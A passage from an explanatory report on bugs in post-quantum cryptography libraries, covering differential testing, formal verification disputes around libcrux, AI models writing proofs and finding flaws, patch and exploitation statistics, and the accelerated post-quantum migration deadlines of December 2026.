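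Comparing two libraries' signatures can also reveal a faulty mask when the randomness is fixed. But the rebuilt test covered only ML-DSA-65, the middle size, and left out randomised signing.

### Tests built from old mistakes

Another approach is to write a test for every kind of mistake that programmers are known to have made. *Crucible*, by the security company Symbolic Software, describes 78 such tests for ML-KEM and 51 for ML-DSA, each tied to a type of bug and a rule in the standard. The company found no vulnerabilities in 1,296 test runs on 15 implementations, including its own.

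It did find two departures from the standard. Kyber's original reference program and two collections based on older code accepted public keys that contained the value 3,329. Bouncy Castle, a widely used Java library, accepted a private key that was missing one byte of z, the secret string used to derive the substitute key. An attacker would not normally control the private key file, but a damaged key should cause an error instead of silently giving wrong results.

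A clean result often covers only part of the test suite. Most libraries don't let outside programs call their internal functions, so 45 of the 78 ML-KEM tests could not run on them. CIRCL passed all 33 that did run, although its private-key loader still skips the range check. Such a suite is best at stopping old bugs from returning, and maintainers can add a test whenever someone finds a new bug.

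### What a proof covers

An ML-KEM-768 ciphertext has 2⁸⁷⁰⁴ possible values, so testing can't cover them all. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to cover every input at once. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* distinguishes three properties developers may want to prove: the program never does anything undefined, such as reading outside its memory; its output is correct; and its timing reveals no secrets. A library may have proofs for only some of these properties, or for only some of its files.

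Amazon's engineers use different tools for the two kinds of code in mlkem-native. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) reports 191 proofs of memory and type safety for the library's C code. Each C function has a contract that states what its inputs must satisfy and what it guarantees about its output. For example, if a function is safe only for numbers below 20,000, the tool proves that it is safe for every number in that range and that every function that calls it passes it only numbers in that range. Lee and colleagues explain that checking the callers is essential in ML-DSA code because whether a programmer can safely leave out a reduction also depends on other functions.

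A memory-safety proof would not catch a logic error such as Dilithium's repeated masks. A further 36 proofs provide stronger guarantees for the fastest parts of mlkem-native, which are written in assembly language for particular processors. They show that this code gives the right output, stays within its memory and does not leak secrets through its timing. These proofs apply to the final machine code, so a compiler can't undo the precautions, as Clang did with Kyber's reference program.

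The documentation for mlkem-native nevertheless warns that formal verification is "never absolute". A proof can start from a specification that doesn't match the standard or a model that doesn't match the real processor, and the proof tool can have bugs. According to bshastry, before version 1.1.0 the developers also fixed code that read four bytes too many and code that failed to erase secrets.

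Apple has gone further and proved that its C code computes what the standards prescribe. Its engineers translated the C code by hand into a mathematical language and used a tool to prove that the translation matched. A second tool converted the translation for the proof assistant Isabelle, where the engineers proved in more than 50,000 steps that it was equivalent to FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. They then proved that each assembly routine does the same as the C routine it replaces.

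The work exposed a missing step in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code. In rare cases, a number could exceed the range the code was designed to handle, which made the output wrong. Apple reports that conventional tests would not have caught this. Apple still runs conventional tests because the proofs assume that the compiler works correctly and don't cover every message length.

| Library | What the proofs cover | What they assume or leave out |
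|---|---|---|
| mlkem-native | C: memory and type safety. Assembly: also correct output and constant timing | Correct output of the C code as a whole |
| Apple corecrypto | Correct output of the C and ARM assembly code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The compiler, some ML-DSA message lengths, timing leaks |
| Microsoft SymCrypt | Safety and correct output of the Rust code for ML-KEM | Hand-reviewed models of some processor instructions |
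| libcrux | Safety and correct output of many core Rust modules | In February 2026, the top level of ML-DSA signing and verification; timing of the compiled program |

### What went wrong in libcrux

Cryspen, the company that developed libcrux, writes its post-quantum code in Rust and uses a tool called hax to translate it into F*, a language for proofs. Secret numbers have their own type in the code, and Cryspen's tools reject any attempt to divide them, compare them or branch on them. This work has found serious bugs. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* credits the verification with finding KyberSlash.

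But libcrux also contains code without proofs. In November 2025 Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA package produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two ARM machines. On processors without a special instruction for the SHA-3 hash function, libcrux used a substitute routine that passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the hashes. Cryspen would have caught the bug by running an ordinary known-answer test on such a machine. An outside developer filed the security advisory.

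Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software then searched Cryspen's libraries for more mistakes. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes five, including a message counter that could wrap round to zero and reuse an encryption nonce, a number that must never repeat. None of the five was in the arithmetic of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Kobeissi argued that Cryspen's advertising had led users to expect guarantees for the whole library, when the proofs covered only part of it.

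Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged that he had introduced the faulty substitute routine and promised clearer documentation. He wrote that bugs usually appear in the unverified code around a verified core, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. He also pointed to HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers had found mistakes in the specifications twice in nine years, but most of the other bugs were in a small amount of unverified C code.

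Kobeissi's answer, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), identified two mistakes in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. The clearest mistake is in decompression, which turns a decoded bit back into a coefficient. The correct calculation for a single bit is to multiply it by 3,329, add 1, divide by 2 and round down, so 0 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 1,665. The specification added 1,664 instead of 1, so 0 became 832 and 1 became 2,496. The faulty proof contained the claim that any twelve-bit number fits into one bit.

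The running code was correct in all three places, so these mistakes do not directly contradict Bhargavan's statement. But they show that nobody had completed the relevant proofs, because a proof that correct code matches an incorrect specification would have failed. Cryspen's build system accepted slow or unfinished modules without checking them, and its documentation listed some of them as fully verified.

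Five days later, Kobeissi reported mistakes in the running ML-DSA code as well. One was in the verifier's check on the size of the coefficients of z. In ML-DSA-44, the signature format can hold coefficients up to 131,072, and a verifier must reject any of 130,994 or more. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a programmer had doubled one constant, so libcrux set the limit at 262,066, which no coefficient could reach. The verifier also failed to check the last of the running totals in the list of hints. Both mistakes were in modules that the build system accepted without proof, and Cryspen fixed them on 4 March.

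A third mistake was in the specification of a processor instruction that multiplies two numbers, x and y. The specification multiplied x by itself and ignored y. The real processor multiplied correctly, so the mistake affected no signatures, but proofs that relied on this specification were less trustworthy.

In April, Symbolic Software (2026) described a weakness in hax. If a programmer leaves out a certain annotation on a loop, hax produces a model of the loop that can't support any claim about what the loop does. Its example was ML-DSA's signing loop, which discards results that would reveal something about the secret.

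Another verifier bug became public in May. According to RustSec, an attacker who had generated a malicious key could get the version for Intel-type processors to accept an invalid signature. The bug would not help the attacker impersonate someone whose key was generated honestly. GitLab's entry for the flaw, *libcrux-ml-dsa* (2026), links to a change in Wycheproof, a public collection of test inputs for catching cryptographic mistakes, so other libraries can probably now test for it.

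Kobeissi has an interest in the dispute, because his company sells audits and maintains its own ML-KEM library. But Cryspen accepted several fixes, which supports his technical points. The latest version of his paper counts 13 bugs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code, but judged that the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran them automatically. The paper now refers to CE Labs, a cryptographic engineering company that Cryspen spun off in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

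### Models as testers and proof writers

Proofs have been rare in cryptographic software mainly because they take so much specialist work. Amazon's engineers wrote all their proofs for mlkem-native's assembly code by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM and ML-DSA versions of the number-theoretic transform, along with the finished ML-KEM proof, and asked it to write the ML-DSA proof. The two transforms are similar, but ML-DSA uses larger numbers. Claude wrote a draft, and an engineer corrected it with Claude's help. According to Kostic and Chapman, the proofs for the transform and its inverse took two weeks.

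The next task was to prove correct the routine that turns random bytes into coefficients and discards any that are out of range. The ML-KEM version has 150 lines of code but needed 2,800 lines of proof. This time Claude could run the proof checker itself, and it finished the proof for the ML-DSA version in a week with some guidance. Both tasks started from a closely related proof, so they don't show how well Opus 4.6 would have done without one.

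Microsoft uses agents more widely. SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, has a new ML-KEM implementation in Rust with complete proofs in Lean. Agents help translate the standard into a Lean specification and write the proofs, and people review the specification. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," said SymCrypt engineer Son Ho (quoted in Lean, 2026). Similar tools are available outside the largest companies. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) converted production cryptographic code into Lean and used two commercial AI provers to complete the proofs.

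A proof checker rejects invalid steps, so writing proofs is a safer task for a model than most programming. The model could still prove the wrong statement or add an unjustified assumption, with results much like those in libcrux. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* therefore requires that the final theorem contain no unreviewed assumptions. Microsoft can also run its specification as a program and compare the results with official test answers, which would have exposed libcrux's faulty decompression rule.

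Models can also help with ordinary tests. The programs that bshastry used to compare libraries were only about a hundred lines each, so an agent could easily write similar ones. The agent should also measure which lines of the library run, or it could repeat the mistake of the first campaign.

An agent could also take each numbered step of a standard such as FIPS 204, find the lines of code that implement it and test them. Symbolic Software believes a careful comparison with FIPS 204 would have caught both verifier bugs in libcrux. Each step would give the agent a specific rule to check, and having such a rule made a large difference in Anthropic's tests on logic errors.

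### Checking a model's bug reports

These methods can also supply the correctness checks that agents lack for most cryptographic bugs. Suppose a model reports that libcrux's limit for z is wrong. It can generate a test key, produce a signature with a z coefficient of 131,000, and give it to several libraries. If libcrux accepts the signature and the others reject it, the maintainer can run the example to confirm the disagreement, then check FIPS 204 to see which library is right.

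A disagreement between libraries doesn't show that the bug matters. If an agent had reported all 25,461 disagreements over private keys, every report would have been accurate, but reporting them all would have wasted a lot of the maintainers' time. The agent would need to group the disagreements by cause and work out what an attacker could gain from each.

Proofs can also help with repairs. In the abstract of the Amazon talk, Kostic, Becker and colleagues report some success in using AI to reorganise mlkem-native's code. The proofs run fast enough that the model can try again when a change breaks one. A model proposing a fix for a vulnerability could use them in the same way, although they would protect only the properties they cover.

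A failed proof is weaker evidence of a bug than a crash is, because the proof may be incomplete or the specification may be wrong. An agent that compared libcrux's decompression code with the faulty specification would have reported a bug in correct code.

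## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI bug-finding

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, report it, patch it and get the patch installed before users are any safer. Attackers also have to find and confirm a flaw, but then they only need to write an exploit. Defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, because one remaining flaw is enough for an attacker.

Suppose a library contains ten serious flaws, and a search has an 80% chance of finding each. A defender who searches once will find eight on average. An attacker with an equally good but independent search then has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the remaining two. But an attacker who runs the same model in the same way will tend to miss the same two. Searching first therefore helps defenders most when their model is at least as good as the attackers'. wolfSSL was already testing its code with Claude Opus when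 Mythos Preview found eight more vulnerabilities, and an attacker with a model like Mythos could have found them first.

### Finding and confirming flaws

Neither side has a lasting lead in finding flaws. Developers know their own code better, but anyone can read an open-source library, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

Confirming a flaw takes much more work than suspecting one. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 searches of open-source projects by the model Qwen3.8-Flash. In an average search, the model identified 32 possible flaws and started checking 24 of them, but it abandoned 63% of those checks. Checking a suspicion took 11.1 times as much work as forming it. Both sides face this extra work, but an attacker can drop every suspicion that doesn't lead to an exploit. A defender who reports suspicions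 without checking them passes the work on to the maintainers.

Zhang and colleagues also used this cost as a defence by adding decoys, which look vulnerable but whose dangerous code never runs. In a small example, the dangerous code runs only if the square of an input leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. Someone who knows that 15 is 3 times 5 can quickly see that this never happens, because the square would also have to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and no square does. If the defender uses two enormous secret primes instead of 3 and 5, an agent has no practical way to rule the decoy out.

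Five models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities on the same budget when the code contained decoys. An agent warned about the decoys still found 37.2% fewer. But decoys would also waste the time of the good-faith outside reviewers that open-source cryptographic libraries depend on.

### Reporting and patching them

Defenders slow down most after they have found a flaw. Under Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic has searched open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Its figures for 2 November 2026 show how few findings had led to a patch:

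| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. It sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first.

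VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had patched about 4% or 12% of the reported flaws, depending on whose count is right.

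Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who made the count, called this a "staggering failure" and said the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. But Anthropic's own total of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 noted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds details of each flaw until its disclosure window closes. The number of reported flaws in the ledger also more than doubled in those two months, so many maintainers had little time to respond.

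Garrity also took a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws during the wait. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Better evidence of independent discovery is that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find these flaws, attackers can too.

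*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Mythos and fix in their own products. Large companies may be coping better than volunteers. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Maintainers also have to work out which reports matter. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by November. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings doesn't contradict this, because it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers choose not to fix. Maintainers also rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the flaws that both had rated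 by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Some maintainers patch quickly. wolfSSL says it fixes flaws an average of 36 hours after they are reported. But Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the serious flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The 36 hours don't include the wait for a release. wolfSSL reserved a CVE number for its half-finished ML-KEM comparison on 15 April, but released the fixed version only in June. If it wrote the fix at its usual speed, attackers could have read the corrected code in its public repository for weeks before most users received it.

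### Why defenders could gain in the end

Fuzzing is the usual precedent for the view that defenders will gain. Developers and attackers can run fuzzers equally easily, but developers now run them continuously, through services such as OSS-Fuzz, and fix many of the bugs before release. An attacker who runs the same tool on the finished program will find much less. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, similarly called Mythos Preview a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers get a comparable model.

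This works only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them. A commenter called wtarreau on the Linux news site LWN suspected that they already were, and that the surge in reports came from clearing an old backlog. Replying in *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) agreed that this made sense and recommended checking new code just as carefully before accepting it. A developer who finds a flaw before release doesn't need to coordinate a disclosure or persuade users to install a patch. AISLE's system caught six OpenSSL bugs at this stage.

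The argument is stronger for the core of a post-quantum library than for most software. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are now fixed standards, whereas a browser keeps gaining features that can bring new flaws. The core code is also tiny compared with a browser's, so defenders can review all of it with every new model and gradually replace tests with proofs. The code around the core changes more often, so defenders may never clear the backlog of bugs there. In Firefox, each new model has found serious bugs that earlier ones missed.

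### Why a patch helps attackers first

A published patch shows attackers where the old code was wrong, so they can skip searching for the bug and test an exploit on their own copy of the unpatched version. Mythos built eight Windows exploits from patches, each in less than six hours. A patch for wolfSSL's ML-KEM-1024 comparison would be easy to interpret, because the 32 bytes it adds to the comparison are the ones an attacker would alter.

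Users take much longer than that to install patches. Organisations took an average of 38 days to fix a vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 in 2024, according to data from the security company Synack in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Attackers have also become faster, although estimates of their speed vary enormously. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from 72 hours to 24. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The two companies are evidently measuring different things.

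Attackers can sometimes download an exploit that someone else has written. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, 87% of the number it reviewed in all of 2025. But more code online doesn't always mean more working attacks. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, and that many of the repositories contain no exploit code.

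### What attackers did with the flaws of 2026

If AI had given attackers a large advantage, they should have exploited many more flaws in 2026. The number of known flaws did grow. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that organisations were also clearing backlogs and publishing more security notices on GitHub.

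VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. If that share held while the total rose from 48,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws would double from about 670 to 1,400. Zero Day Clock, which tracks both exploited flaws and all catalogued flaws (CVEs), warns against dividing one count by the other, since the number of CVEs rose partly because more organisations gained the right to issue them.

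Direct counts of exploited flaws are more informative, and they show no surge in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication. The Next Web gives VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025 as 196 and 194. Among the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded, the share attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. That share should have risen if attackers were using AI to find many flaws before defenders did.

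Attackers also did not favour flaws that AI had helped to find. By mid-year, they had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. By November, they had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. Garrity concluded in July that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

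These figures support that conclusion for publicly known flaws up to mid-2026. They can't include flaws that attackers found with a model and exploited undetected. Much more capable models have appeared since then, and attackers may not yet have had time to exploit the thousands of flaws recorded in the autumn.

Attackers use AI in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and breaches linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group (CyberScoop, 2026). The report describes these as the most notable cases, not typical ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, so its reports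 would not cover attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Where post-quantum patches arrive late

Chrome and Firefox update themselves, and a cloud company can replace a library on its own servers within days. Most of the post-quantum traffic described earlier passes between such browsers and servers, so attackers would have little time to exploit a published flaw in the browsers' or servers' ML-KEM code.

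Embedded devices can take years to receive a patch. Their makers are the main users of wolfSSL, the library in which 007bsd found the ML-KEM-1024 flaw that reveals private keys. After wolfSSL releases a patch, each manufacturer has to add it to its own product, test the result and deliver it to devices that may rarely go online. Some devices cannot receive updates at all, so devices can remain vulnerable long after a 36-hour fix.

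Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant machines that store an organisation's most valuable keys and sign with them. Their owners update them cautiously, because a failed update could stop a bank from processing payments or a manufacturer from signing software. Certification can also delay patches to cryptographic modules, including software such as OpenSSL's FIPS modules, because a certificate covers a particular version of the code and a change can require new testing. Until that testing is finished, an organisation may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a patched version without a certificate.

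Flaws in signature verification are especially hard to fix on devices that check their own updates. If a device accepts forged signatures, an attacker can install malicious firmware before the patch arrives and use it to block the patch. If the faulty code is in permanent memory, the manufacturer can't correct it at all.

Some manufacturers could instead use LMS or XMSS, hash-based signature schemes that avoid ML-DSA's complicated masks. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) describes them as suitable for signing firmware, but warns that they are secure only if the signer never reuses a one-time key. An operator who restored a signing machine from an old backup could break that rule even if the code had no bugs.

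A patch also can't make a stolen key secret again. If an attacker has copied a company's signing key, they can keep signing malicious updates after the company has fixed its software. The company has to create a new key and get every device to reject the old one. A device that stores the old public key in memory that can't be changed may be unable to reject it.

Bugs in ML-DSA's masks are worse still, because the attacker doesn't need to act before the patch. The Dilithium bug lets an attacker compute the key from any two signatures, including old ones. Someone who reads the patch years later could download two old software updates and compute the key from their signatures. Users therefore have to replace every key that the faulty program ever signed with, even if they see no evidence of an attack. By contrast, an attacker can exploit the wolfSSL comparison flaw only by sending altered ciphertexts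 to an unpatched device. If nobody has done this before the device receives the patch, its key is safe from that attack.

### Cryptographic code written by models

Models also write new code, which could add flaws as fast as other models remove them. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 cryptographic programming tasks in Python, such as encrypting a message or checking a certificate. Each task had three versions: a request for production-ready code with no mention of security, an explicit request for good security practice, and a request that included bad advice, such as switching off certificate checks for compatibility. Each model answered every version five times.

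Between 56.0% and 89.1% of the programs contained at least one vulnerability, depending on the model. Adding security instructions reduced the share of vulnerable programs across all seven models only slightly, from 74.2% to 71.7%. The models often avoided the mistake named in the instructions but made others, such as encrypting a message without protecting it against tampering.

These numbers are a poor guide to current models. The best-known models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the programs, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' about 86% of the time in a sample of 210. The small model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had the lowest rate and Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, which suggests that the rate does not simply measure skill. Longer programs may have given the judge more to criticise. The tasks mostly involved using cryptography in applications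 rather than writing the arithmetic of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The judge also could not measure timing leaks.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested three older models on writing Rust programs for two common encryption methods. Only 23.3% of the 240 programs compiled, and the researchers' own checker for cryptographic mistakes found a vulnerability in 57% of those. CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose checker, found none of these vulnerabilities and raised two false alarms. A modern agent would fix the compilation errors by itself, but it could still miss the vulnerabilities if it relied on a general-purpose checker.

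More recent agents copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write it again. Each project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere was secure and one in which it contained a memory error. The agents' code was secure 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, in the version with the error. Yet when asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time.

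Programmers have spread post-quantum bugs in the same way, though Sun and colleagues did not study cryptography. Dilithium's optimised program inherited the repeated masks from the reference program, and KyberSlash affected many libraries that had adapted the same division. An agent that adds ML-DSA to an old code base could copy a division that leaks secrets. Asking another agent to review the result should catch some of these mistakes, since the agents in the study recognised most of their own errors when asked.

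Programmers may also become less careful. Shakya, Wijesiriwardana and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Coding Drift in LLM-Assisted Post-Quantum Cryptography Development*, describe a developer who at first checks that AI-written code runs in constant time, but after many plausible answers starts accepting code that merely passes its tests, and eventually loses the skill and motivation to check it. This concern is reasonable, because most of the post-quantum bugs described earlier passed ordinary tests. Shakya and colleagues propose a programming tool that awards points for finding flaws and rejecting insecure suggestions. However, they present no data, and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their model in large-scale industrial settings.

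Microsoft's work on SymCrypt shows that AI-written cryptography can also meet a very high standard. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that verifying ML-KEM's number-theoretic transform originally took about six months. An agent can now write the specification, code and proof for an additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The team used agents this way to explore new algorithms and optimisations, and its verified code includes an experimental version of ML-DSA.

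A proof of this kind would have exposed Dilithium's repeated masks if the specification was right. It doesn't cover timing leaks, so Microsoft tests the compiled program for them separately. Ho and colleagues do not consider the experimental code ready for production. wolfSSL is more cautious and still writes its code by hand, using AI only to test it.

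## Disclosure, access and the hurried move to post-quantum cryptography

Official timetables had given most organisations years to test post-quantum code before they relied on it. In the first week of December 2026, browser makers and AI companies brought their plans forward and US agencies called for faster migration, after AI models found weaknesses in the older cryptography that post-quantum schemes will replace. Developers now have less time to find flaws in the new code, and attackers have better tools for finding them.

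### The first week of December 2026

Rumours had been spreading for a week before Anthropic published its lattice papers, which contain no practical attack, on 30 November. According to a timeline by thezvi, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells".

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners and suppliers of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency wants owners to find out where they use public-key cryptography and give priority to the signatures that protect firmware, because the hardware that checks them may be impossible to update. It also wants them to leave enough memory and processing power to change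 algorithms again later.

The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, but called on government and industry to upgrade quickly. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed this second statement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

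The Financial Times reported that the NSA was worried about a discovery separate from the Anthropic lattice papers that early coverage had linked to the warnings. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this discovery new and valid. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the NSA had approached the two companies before the rumours began and wanted only small teams that coordinated closely with the agency to do such research. Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* says the New York Times described this as a request to suspend the research, whereas under HeadTopics' account small teams could continue it.

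In a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies announced no pause in their research.

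### What outsiders could work out

The companies did not name the affected schemes. Mozilla says in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that nobody has told it the details, but it understands that ordinary computers can now attack at least one widely used public-key system much more efficiently. Its engineers assume that a well-funded state might be able to break such a system, which would threaten a few valuable targets but not most users.

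Several cryptographers suspect that the weakness is in the elliptic curve P-256. Google and Mozilla had announced by 4 December that they were moving away from it. Their announcements are only indirect evidence of a weakness, because the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015 and Mozilla said it had no inside information. Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that nothing suggested the browser makers believed a practical break existed, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out that no public paper describes the weakness, so outsiders don't know whether it extends to other curves.

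If an attack costs millions of dollars per key, the attacker will choose valuable keys, such as a certificate authority's, which can be used to certify millions of websites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces a plan for Chrome to stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to an affected website will then see a full-page warning. The website can fix this with a certificate from an authority that uses another pre-quantum scheme, so the change removes one suspect curve but doesn't make the web's certificates post-quantum.

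### The new deadlines

An executive order of June 2026 had already moved the US government's deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* says the new deadline covers the whole federal transition, while AFCEA, a defence communications association, says it applies to critical systems. The order requires each agency to appoint someone to lead the migration, according to a House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026).

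| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Migrate their own systems, critical ones first | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Introduce post-quantum certificates | 2027, previously 2029 |
| Google | Complete its own transition | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Migrate at least their critical systems | End of 2030, previously 2035 |
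| Large UK organisations | Have a plan, then complete the migration | 2028, then 2035 |

According to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, the US and UK authorities share a target date of the start of 2031. That fits the US order, but Infosecurity Magazine reports an NCSC timetable that runs until 2035. Both dates could be right if the UK's 2031 target covers only the most important systems.

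Google set its 2029 target in March 2026 and prioritised authentication, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). Cloudflare adopted the same target in April, after new estimates suggested that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take a much smaller quantum computer than experts had thought. In December it moved its certificates forward by another two years, Tom's Hardware reports.

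Cloudflare, Google and Mozilla all plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format that avoids sending several large signatures with every connection. The certificate authority arranges a batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. A website proves that its certificate is in the batch by sending the hashes on the path to the top. For a batch of about a million certificates, that path has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. The total is 640 bytes, about a quarter the size of one ML-DSA-44 signature.

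### Less time to find the bugs

These deadlines reduce the time in which an attacker can exploit a weakness in older cryptography, but they also bring new code into use earlier. Bernstein assumes that developers find and fix a fifth of the remaining severe flaws in ML-DSA libraries each year, which would leave 64% after two years. On that assumption, the library of an organisation that switches in 2027 instead of 2029 is about 1.6 times as likely to contain a severe flaw at the time of the switch.

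AI could raise or lower that rate. A maintainer with a strong model might find several years' worth of bugs in a few months, but an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before the patches reach users.

The review period can end quickly, as it did with Firefox. When Bernstein looked in 2026, Firefox had not yet rolled out ML-DSA. By November, according to Mozilla, it accepted post-quantum certificates from organisations that run their own certificate systems. Public websites can't use them yet, because no publicly trusted authority issues such certificates. Mozilla says its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code is formally verified. That is an advantage, but the bugs in libcrux were often in parts that the proofs did not cover.

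The hurry also affects the code around the core. In *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) wrote in April that he had been drafting an article that recommended switching key agreement at once but taking time to redesign protocols for larger signatures. He abandoned it because a 2029 deadline left too little time. Developers will instead have to fit ML-DSA signatures into formats designed for signatures of about 64 bytes. Most of the flaws that AI has found in cryptographic libraries were in code that handles such formats, so a rushed migration is most likely to add new flaws there.

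Delaying the move to post-quantum cryptography would not make users safer overall if the older schemes are already weakening. Organisations could reduce the risk from new bugs by combining an old scheme with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

### Bernstein's forecast of broken keys

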